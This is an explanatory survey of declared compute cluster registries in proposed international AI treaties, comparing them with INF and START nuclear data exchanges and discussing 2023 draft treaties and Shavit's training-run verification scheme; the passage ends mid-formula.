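# Declared compute cluster registries in proposed international AI treaties

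## What a declared cluster registry is and how cluster size is measured

A declared compute cluster registry is a list of large groups of AI chips that an international body would compile from states' reports. Several draft treaties and research papers propose one. Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems could use the registry to check on each other, because the machines that do the training are easier to find and count than anything else involved. No such treaty is in force, and the bodies that would receive the declarations do not exist.

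Registries are nearly standard in proposals for international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals and finds a registry of chip locations in seven of them.

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that AI systems need, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA designs. A cluster is a set of AI chips that can work on one task because they share a building or a network. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds and where. The registry is the standing record that the treaty body builds from these declarations and later updates.

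### What a state would hand over

The most detailed specification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, the MIRI draft. Under it, each state would report the location of every cluster above a set size, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the links that connect them. Inspectors could calculate a cluster's speed from the type and quantity of its chips. Serial numbers would let them detect whether a state had shown them the same chips at two sites, and the network links would help them determine whether ten racks of chips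 are ten small machines or one large one.

The draft's list does not include each cluster's owner. A state would answer for every cluster on its territory, whoever owned it, so the treaty can function without this information. But inspectors who wanted to know what a cluster was doing would soon ask who owned it and who was renting it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that most AI development takes place on chips that developers rent from cloud companies.

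Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international AI chip registry, which would be based on sales, unlike a cluster registry, which is based on what states declare. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a chip to a ledger, and auditors would search the ledger for missing chips. A body that held both registries could subtract the chips a country had declared from the chips makers had shipped there, and any left over would need explaining.

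In the MIRI draft, the declarations go to a Coalition Technical Body, which answers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Body's staff would coordinate inspections of the declared sites, approve or refuse chip transfers, and tell a state to move its chips to fewer sites if there were too many sites to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, describes a much lighter arrangement. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out chips would check for that notice before granting access. This would create a record of training runs but no inventory of hardware.

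A state might agree to declare its clusters because a shared count could reduce suspicion between states. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Heavy, unexplained spending on AI chips could cause similar suspicion. But the count is itself sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal other strategic information, and a body that kept the whole world's list would be an obvious target for spies.

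### Why the proposals count chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people to combine them. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no government can recall them once they are public. Skilled people are scarce, but they are hard to measure and have civil liberties. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, usually in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

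Advanced AI chips are also expensive and come from very few places. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 NVIDIA H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. To make such chips in secret, a country would have to reproduce much of that supply chain.

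Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison raised a serious objection to counting chips in 2023, which Sastry and colleagues quote. They argued that nuclear weapons are tangible and countable, while the essence of AI is conceptual and its main advances happen in people's heads. Today's leading models do need enormous amounts of hardware, which is a good answer for now, but the objection gets stronger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a cluster one-ninth the size could do the same job. A limit set in chips therefore becomes looser every year unless somebody lowers it or slows the research. It also does little about small specialised models that are dangerous in one narrow field.

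Counting data centres instead would be simpler in one respect, because buildings do not move, but it would include many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers requiring states to report every data centre above about 5 megawatts (MW), but rejects the rule because there are hundreds or thousands of such sites, some of them run classified government networks, and more than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI. That last figure dates from 2024, and most of the largest AI sites have opened since, so the non-AI share is probably lower now. The argument still holds, and inspectors who entered a data centre would look for the AI chips anyway.

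### Speed, totals and the time that connects them

Proposals set limits in both FLOP and FLOP/s, which are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. Training limits cap total FLOP. For example, the MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Cluster limits are set in FLOP/s or number of chips, and a cluster above the limit must be declared or monitored.

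One formula connects them:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 50% utilisation, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, a cluster of 1,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, does about 4.9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in a little over 23 days. The same run takes nearly eight months with 100 chips and a bit more than two days with 10,000.

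This is why a treaty about training includes a list of chips, which are easier for outsiders to count than the FLOP used in a past computation. Once a verifier knows what chips a cluster has, the formula gives the time a forbidden run would take. A cautious verifier who did not know the utilisation could assume 100%, which gives the shortest possible time, just under 12 days for the 1,000 chips above. The MIRI draft uses the same relation in reverse, limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s or the equivalent so that an illegally large run on one of them would be impractically slow. This calculation assumes that each cluster works alone. A developer could get around the limit by joining several small clusters over a fast network, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection, or work together on a task.

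Chips also differ in speed, so a raw count would mislead. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100. A chip three times as fast counts as three. The MIRI draft sets the unit at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number. The precision matters because chips generally work faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, explains in *Largest AI Data Center* that it counts at 8-bit precision, where an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. An H100 counts as one under either method, but a chip that matched it at 16 bits and ran no faster at 8 would count as one H100-equivalent in the MIRI draft and half of one in Epoch's data.

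The draft also states the unit in terms of total processing performance, which avoids much of this problem. This measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800. Negotiators would have to write one rule into the treaty, or two honest states could declare different sizes for the same hardware.

### How large clusters are now

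Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site first. Amazon owns the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the site's computing hardware could draw about 1,037 MW, compared with the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Measured in chips, Meta's Prometheus was the largest site Epoch had observed by May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch projected that it would pass one million in July.

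Few sites are this large. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, so a registry of only the largest sites would be short, and it would probably miss most of the world's chips. At the end of March 2026, the sites in Epoch's data held about 5.2 million H100-equivalents, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, compared with the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold through 2025. Epoch looked for the biggest sites first and doubts that it missed many larger ones, which suggests that much of the remainder is in smaller sites.

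Figures for training runs are less complete, because developers often do not publish them. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models are free to download, and both exceed the draft's ban threshold. Current hardware permits much larger runs. At 50% utilisation, 760,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 45 minutes. In 90 days they could do roughly 3 × 10^27, nearly 600 times the figure for gpt-oss-120B. These calculations assume that one training run uses all the chips, but operators often divide a site among many jobs and customers.

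### The four tasks of any regime

Whatever limits the parties chose, states would have to declare their clusters, and someone would have to check that the declarations are true, that they are complete, and that the declared chips do only what the agreement allows. Researchers divide these four tasks in slightly different ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared uses of computing power from undeclared ones, while Koopmanschap and Barten treat newly made chips as a separate problem.

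Koopmanschap and Barten expect declarations at entry to cover most existing chips. But a government must first find out what private companies hold on its territory, and then keep the list current in an industry where the size of the largest site doubles every seven months.

To test whether a declaration is true, inspectors can visit, count the chips and compare serial numbers. From a distance, states can use their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Epoch publishes power estimates based on satellite images, permits and company documents, and reports that they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but with errors of that order, a distant observer would catch a state that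 declared only a tenth of a cluster and miss one that left out a fifth, so detecting the smaller omission would require an on-site inspection.

Completeness is harder to check, because even a perfect count of declared sites gives no direct evidence about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this task would become unmanageable before the others if the limit fell towards small clusters, since a small cluster can pass for an ordinary building.

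Inspectors would also need to check what the chips are doing, which specialists call chip-use verification. The same hardware can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. Internet traffic gives a rough clue. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster serving customers needs constant traffic, while one training a model usually reads data stored on site. Baker and colleagues describe ways to get firmer proof, including security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network or measure power, and staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. Experts disagree widely on how long that would take. The UN Scientific Advisory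 Board reports estimates for hardware verification that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. If hardware verification isn't feasible, the MIRI draft's crude fallback is to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off.

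## Data exchanges in the INF and START treaties, 1987 to 2026

From 1987 until 2023, Washington and Moscow regularly told each other how many nuclear missiles they had and where they kept them. Three treaties required it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I (1991) reduced the two sides' long-range, or strategic, forces, and New START (2010) reduced them further. None of the three is still in force, but they are the closest precedent for rival powers declaring sensitive hardware to each other. (The declarations that states make to the International Atomic Energy Agency and under the chemical weapons ban are a second model, and one with more civilian industry in it.)

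### The INF lists and how inspectors tested them

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data when they signed the INF Treaty. A memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, lists every missile and launcher by type and site as of 1 November 1987. It lists 40 missiles, including four spares, and 36 launchers at the American base at Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany, and gives the base's location to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, about 30 metres on the ground. For the Soviet base at Postavy, it lists nine missiles and nine launchers.

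The list mattered because the parties could keep these missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them. Transit could last no more than 25 days, and neither side could add new bases. A single missile anywhere else was therefore a violation, regardless of why it was there. The MIRI draft, whose commentary connects its articles to existing agreements, has a similar rule for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

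Both sides updated their lists on 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect. According to an official history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. The United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites, including 846 missiles and 289 launchers. The remaining items were support equipment and structures, such as launch canisters and missile transporters.

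Each side then had 60 days to carry out baseline inspections, in which it visited the other's sites and compared them with the list. A team flew to an agreed point of entry and named the site only after it had landed. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and it could spend up to 24 hours on site. It could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold the smallest item covered by the treaty. One team from each country established that size by measuring the other's missiles, launchers and equipment and comparing the results with the declared dimensions.

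According to the same history's chapter on the results, available on the Federation of American Scientists site, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. (An American ambassador later put the American figures at 115 inspections and 133 sites.) Inspectors recorded 7,681 items, compared with 7,771 on the two lists. The Soviet Union had already begun destroying missiles during those weeks, which may explain the gap.

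After the initial data exchange under the INF Treaty, each side sent a full update every six months, with separate notices in between. Each side had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and confirm the destruction within 48 hours. It could also make a quota of short-notice visits to the other's declared and formerly declared sites: 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five more. In the first year, the quota let the United States visit about 15% of the Soviet sites. If it had picked sites at random, a site used to hide a violation would have had roughly a 40% chance of at least one visit in three years.

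The INF Treaty let each side keep inspectors at one of the other's factories. The Votkinsk plant in Russia, which had made the banned SS-20, was still assembling a permitted missile with a stage that looked much the same from outside. Occasional visits would not have shown which missile was leaving the plant, so American inspectors lived there and watched the gates. The Soviet Union got the same right at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made the Pershing II rocket motor. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle long enough to contain a banned missile.

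The inspections went on for 13 years. In a speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Ambassador Stephen Steiner said the United States had conducted 540 inspections and the other parties 311. By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, exactly the number they had declared in June 1988. That match is good evidence that the declared missiles were real and that both sides destroyed them, but it is no evidence about whether either side had undeclared missiles.

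### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s, missiles with a range of about 500 kilometres, under the INF Treaty, and American inspectors confirmed that it destroyed them all (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In March 1990, East Germany's new government disclosed that it also had SS-23s. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation, and Soviet officials replied that they had sent such missiles to Bulgaria, East Germany and Czechoslovakia (Associated Press, in the Roanoke Times, 1990).

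Each of the three recipient countries had received 24 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet declaration had left out these 72 missiles, almost a quarter of the 311 SS-23s now known. Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because it had transferred the missiles two years before signing and the recipients had never joined the treaty. The United States accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, since both sides had understood that all SS-23s would be declared and destroyed. The Soviet argument has some merit on a literal reading of the memorandum, which covers missiles that the parties themselves possessed on 1 November 1987. Some American officials suspected that Moscow had lost track of the missiles and left them out by accident.

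American teams inspected Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but they could not have found the SS-23 missiles because the treaty gave them access only to declared sites. For everything else the United States relied mainly on satellites, and it learned of the missiles only after an East German news report. Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, argued in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the affair illustrated verification problems that any future arms control agreement would have.

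The discovery had modest consequences. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their missiles, and the United States secured the destruction of the connecting sections needed to fit nuclear warheads to the remaining missiles. In 1997, Bulgaria and Slovakia each still held fewer than ten and were resisting American pressure to scrap them. The INF inspections continued, and the superpowers signed START I the year after the discovery.

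A state joining an AI agreement could likewise sell chips to a friendly government or move them to a company abroad before signing, then truthfully declare what was left. An inventory of current holdings won't reveal such a transfer, but a record of production might. If the INF memorandum had listed every SS-23 the Soviet factories had built, comparing that list with the declared holdings would have shown that 72 were missing. The sales-based chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would provide that kind of cross-check.

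### START I and New START

START I limited strategic weapons without abolishing them, so both sides would keep moving and replacing the weapons they had declared. The data memorandum described their forces as of 1 September 1990. The parties were to update it 30 days after the treaty took effect, and baseline inspections would then help verify the figures (Federation of American Scientists, 1991). The Soviet Union then broke up, and four successor states had to join the treaty. It did not take effect until December 1994 (Arms Control Association, *START I at a Glance*).

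The parties exchanged full data twice a year. In between, under the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, a party had five days to report any change, including what had changed, where and when. If the change involved an intercontinental missile for a mobile launcher, the notice also had to give the missile's unique identifier, in effect its serial number. The other side could then track individual missiles, so the same missile could not be counted at two bases.

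Nobody can see from outside how many warheads a missile carries, so START I assigned a fixed number to each type and multiplied it by the number of missiles. In January 1997 the count still included 1,226 warheads in Ukraine, although Russia had already taken all of them back, because the missiles and bombers that once carried them were still there. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997) explains the rule and gives totals of 10,271 declared Soviet warheads at the start and 6,758 in Russia by 1997. The parties accepted a figure they knew was wrong in places because both could check it. Counting a cluster by its chips' top speed involves a similar compromise, since the figure describes what the machines could do rather than what they are doing at the time.

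Moscow also wanted more secrecy under START than under INF. The United States did not normally classify the coordinates of its own sites, but the Soviet Union did not want the public to see where its sensitive facilities were. The two governments therefore put the coordinates and site diagrams in a separate, confidential agreement, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains. Some INF coordinates were precise to a second, while START coordinates were generally precise only to a minute, or about one nautical mile. According to a companion analysis of the START memorandum on the Federation of American Scientists site, the Soviet side feared that anything finer would have military value. If an inspecting party could not tell two similar facilities apart at that precision, it could ask for more detail.

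New START kept the twice-yearly data exchanges and the notifications but reduced the number of inspections. According to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of another. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both sides used all 18 in the first year and together sent 1,800 notifications, nearly five a day. Each side had to notify the other, for example, whenever one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours.

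New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites could watch for it. The treaty did not restore permanent monitoring there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that these notices, the unique identifiers and the visits to missile bases would together be enough to detect any militarily significant breach. New START also limited the actual number of deployed warheads, which inspectors could check on site, instead of using START I's assumed numbers.

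### How the exchanges ended

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty's ban remained in force. The United States later accused Russia of violating the ban and withdrew from the treaty, which lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

New START's data exchange broke down in stages. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant, and in late February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russian notifications stopped on 28 February, according to the State Department (2023). The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld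 its own half-yearly data and notifications and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records these countermeasures and a 2023 American offer to discuss a successor without preconditions, which Russia reportedly declined.

New START expired in February 2026, three years after its data exchange had stopped. A separate agreement from 1988 covers advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and another from 1989, which has no expiry date, covers notice of one major strategic exercise a year. The United States was still sending notices under both in 2023. These agreements reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they do not replace New START because neither includes an inventory of forces or any inspections.

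Without data and inspections, American estimates of Russian forces became less exact. Intelligence could still rule out a large violation of New START, but the United States could no longer determine whether a small one had occurred. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty. The assessment quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* expresses high confidence that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but says it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number.

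### Which features carry over to chips

Most of the record-keeping would carry over to a compute registry, since a start date, agreed categories, a baseline inspection, regular updates and prompt notice of changes would work for almost any durable object. Unique identifiers helped track mobile missiles and should also be useful for chips, which are much easier to move. Parties could share declarations with each other without publishing them, as under START I. Keeping locations secret may matter less for data centres, because outsiders already publish the positions of the largest ones. Operators would probably worry more about inspectors learning who their customers were or how their models worked.

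The number of sites might be manageable, depending on where the parties set the limit. The INF lists covered 161 sites and Epoch AI tracks 99, so a registry of only the largest clusters would be similar in scale to the INF lists, and 20 random visits a year would reach about a fifth of the registered sites. However, INF inspectors checked fewer than 8,000 individual items, while the AI chips sold so far come to more than 20 million H100-equivalents. If all of these were in clusters just above the MIRI draft's limit, there would be more than a million clusters. The real number is surely much lower, because many chips are in large sites, but even with 10,000 clusters, 20 visits a year would reach one in 500.

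Searching for chips would also be harder than searching for missiles. Inspectors at Magna could ignore any vehicle too short for a missile, but chips fit in almost any vehicle, so inspectors at a data centre gate would have to search nearly everything that passed through. The few chip factories are a better place for this kind of monitoring, and a notice before each shipment could work much as it did at Votkinsk, although monitoring the factories would not cover chips already sold.

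Private ownership is a real but partial difference between AI chips and missiles. Governments could order their own officers to admit inspectors to the military bases that held most declared missiles. They would need legal powers to obtain the same access to most AI chips, which belong to companies. But Hercules was also a private company, and Soviet inspectors watched its plant for years. That was easier because Hercules was building weapons for the government, whereas a cloud company has thousands of customers who never agreed to an inspection.

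The analogy between missiles and AI chips is weakest when it comes to intended use. Once the INF elimination period was over, any covered missile was illegal, so inspectors did not have to determine what it was for. An AI chip can be legal for one job and illegal for another in the same building on the same day. The nearest INF equivalent was at Votkinsk, where legal and illegal missiles looked alike, so negotiators agreed to station inspectors at the gates for 13 years. Inspectors at the gates would not be enough for chips, because legality depends on the computation and nothing has to leave the building. Only a complete shutdown of the chips would make the inspectors' job as simple as it was under INF.

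A cluster registry would also go out of date faster than the missile lists did. The INF lists only had to shrink, and strategic missiles stay in service for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and at the recent pace of construction the largest AI site would grow by about 80% between two half-yearly updates. A registry would therefore depend heavily on prompt notices unless the agreement itself slowed construction. A breakdown in the data exchange would also do more damage. In 2024 American analysts could still use years of declarations and inspections to judge a Russian force that had changed only gradually. A year after the last update to a cluster registry, the largest site could be more than three times the size of anything on the list.

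## Calls for an IAEA for AI and the first draft treaties, 2023

In 2023, as Russia was leaving the New START data exchange, AI researchers and company leaders began to propose international inspections of AI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI had already suggested this at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

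The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. The three men thought tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this workable, which is the basic idea behind a cluster registry. But they did not set a threshold for computing power or say who would report it, or to whom. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before individual countries made it law.

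They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop AI systems below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They put the systems of the time, including OpenAI's own, below that threshold. They did not propose a ban on superintelligence because they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

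### What the IAEA does and how the UN responded

Under a standard IAEA safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It gives the agency the design of each facility and regularly reports what material has come in, gone out and stayed. Inspectors visit the declared facilities, compare the operator's books with the state's reports, and count, weigh and sample the material. They also leave seals and cameras so that any movement of material between visits leaves a sign. If the books show more uranium than the inspectors can find, the state has to explain the difference.

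An IAEA for AI would monitor chips instead of uranium, but it would have to start with the United States and China, the countries that are ahead in AI. The IAEA, by contrast, fully inspects only countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, and their weapons programmes stay outside the system.

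The IAEA has had trouble with determined states too. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left it in 1994. In 2019 the agency's director general said it was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology. Data centres have spread much faster than reactors did, so an AI agency would probably face the same strain sooner.

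The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up the idea within three weeks. In his opening remarks at a press briefing on information integrity (2023) on 12 June, he said that the loudest alarms about AI were coming from its own developers and that the world must take them seriously. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes him as "favorable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA. *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023) reports that the IAEA model attracted him because the agency is based on knowledge and has some regulatory powers.

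His position had loosened by 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In his remarks to the Council (2023), Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and gave three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only a body modelled on the IAEA would need a list of clusters, because the IAEA inspects facilities, while ICAO sets standards for national aviation authorities and the climate panel summarises research.

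Guterres also warned the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. The chips used to train a model are much easier to trace than the finished model, which is the main reason the more detailed proposals of that year focused on hardware. Guterres's own first step was to set up an advisory body, and he did not propose any declaration of hardware.

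### The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation

Private researchers wrote the first treaty texts. One of the earliest was Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, describes its terms. The treaty would set two limits on the computation used to train a model. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also research how to make AI systems safe. An International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would be the treaty's governing body.

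Under these limits, only the joint laboratory could have trained DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, because the training compute of both models falls between the two limits. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation would pass the lower limit in a little over two days and reach the upper one in about 19 months.

Both limits apply to training runs. A state can accept a limit on runs without declaring any chips, but the commission would then have no obvious way to learn that a run was under way. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter asking governments for a similar package, has the same weakness. Its four core components are global limits on training computation, a shared safety laboratory, public access to safe models, and a commission to monitor compliance, but they do not include a list of the hardware that the commission would monitor.

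### Miotti's treaty for a global compute cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a fuller text in November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC. Each state would have to prohibit military and civilian AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, including their possession and use. Between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules such as outside audits and information security requirements.

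These limits were far lower than those in the laws governments were then writing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act, as Scholefield and colleagues note, applies its "systemic risk" category from 10^25 FLOP. The American figure is 100,000 times Miotti's Danger Threshold, which a single H100 at 50% utilisation would reach in a little over three weeks.

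The ban on possession goes further than any registry could. A government that joined today would have to stop its citizens from keeping downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and inspecting data centres would not help it do that.

Miotti's definition of a FLOP is also flawed because it covers only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the treaty, read literally, would count almost none of that work. Negotiators could fix this by changing one line.

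Miotti expected the thresholds to need lowering as algorithms improved, and proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. With the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the 10^24 limit would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after the first year to stay equally strict. Some researchers think annual reviews are too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

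The treaty would commit states only to negotiate in good faith towards creating an agency, which would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control very powerful AI. In the meantime, states would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, so it could start as an agreement between those two countries or between two countries with hardly any chips.

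Unlike the open letter's core components, Miotti's text covers hardware. Article V outlined a cluster registry two years before the MIRI draft. It requires each state to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. The reporting must allow outsiders to verify the hardware in declared facilities and help them detect secret ones.

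Another article requires each state to prepare and test plans for halting a dangerous training run before it crosses the Moratorium Threshold or immediately afterwards. A government can't do that unless it already knows where the large clusters are and who can switch them off. It would also have to act quickly, because the largest sites could pass the threshold in under an hour.

### A single exempt laboratory

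Bilge proposed letting the joint laboratory exceed the cap on training. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a similar exemption. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. In a policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, the exemption starts at 10^24 FLOP.

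The argument for MAGIC is that it would end the race between AI developers. Competition gives companies a reason to cut corners on safety, while a laboratory without competitors could take its time and keep its models under heavy security. States might also accept a cap more readily if they expected a share of what the laboratory produced.

The objection is that an exemption defeats the purpose of the cap, which exists because nobody, including an international laboratory with good security, knows how to build such systems safely. If the limit is low enough to exceed without harm, governments will ask why their own important projects can't exceed it too. Neither MAGIC nor a company should exceed a limit high enough to mark real danger. It is also easier to persuade states to accept a rule that binds everyone than one that exempts a favoured group.

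Which side is right depends on where the danger comes from. A single secure laboratory would be a real improvement if the danger is reckless competition or the theft of a model. If the danger is that people will lose control of a system they do not understand, the objection seems stronger to me than the case for the laboratory, unless researchers could learn enough from small steps to know when to stop.

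Small steps still need a large computer at some point, and the laboratory's members would have to agree on when to stop.

Miotti's treaty text has no such exemption. Article VI would let the future agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. This avoids favouring one group, but the text does not specify how the agency would gather that evidence while every member state prohibited such systems.

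An exempt laboratory would make violations easier for inspectors to identify, because any run above the cap at any other address would be a violation, whatever its purpose, just as any INF missile away from a listed site was. But the laboratory would need a very large cluster of its own, which the host country could seize, so inspectors would have to monitor its chips more closely than any others.

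### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

None of these texts explains how an inspector would establish what a cluster had been used for. Yonadav Shavit had proposed a method in March 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a language model from the AI company DeepMind. The method was meant to let a government prove to others that nobody on its territory had carried out a forbidden training run, without handing over its companies' models or data.

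Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Under the scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model.

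Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training records behind any snapshots of model weights they found. They would test whether each record was genuine, for example by repeating short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. A genuine record would show how much computation the run used, and a snapshot that no record explained would be evidence of a hidden run.

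Sampling is what makes this affordable. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of a country's chips, and inspectors examined *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one chip from the run would be

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

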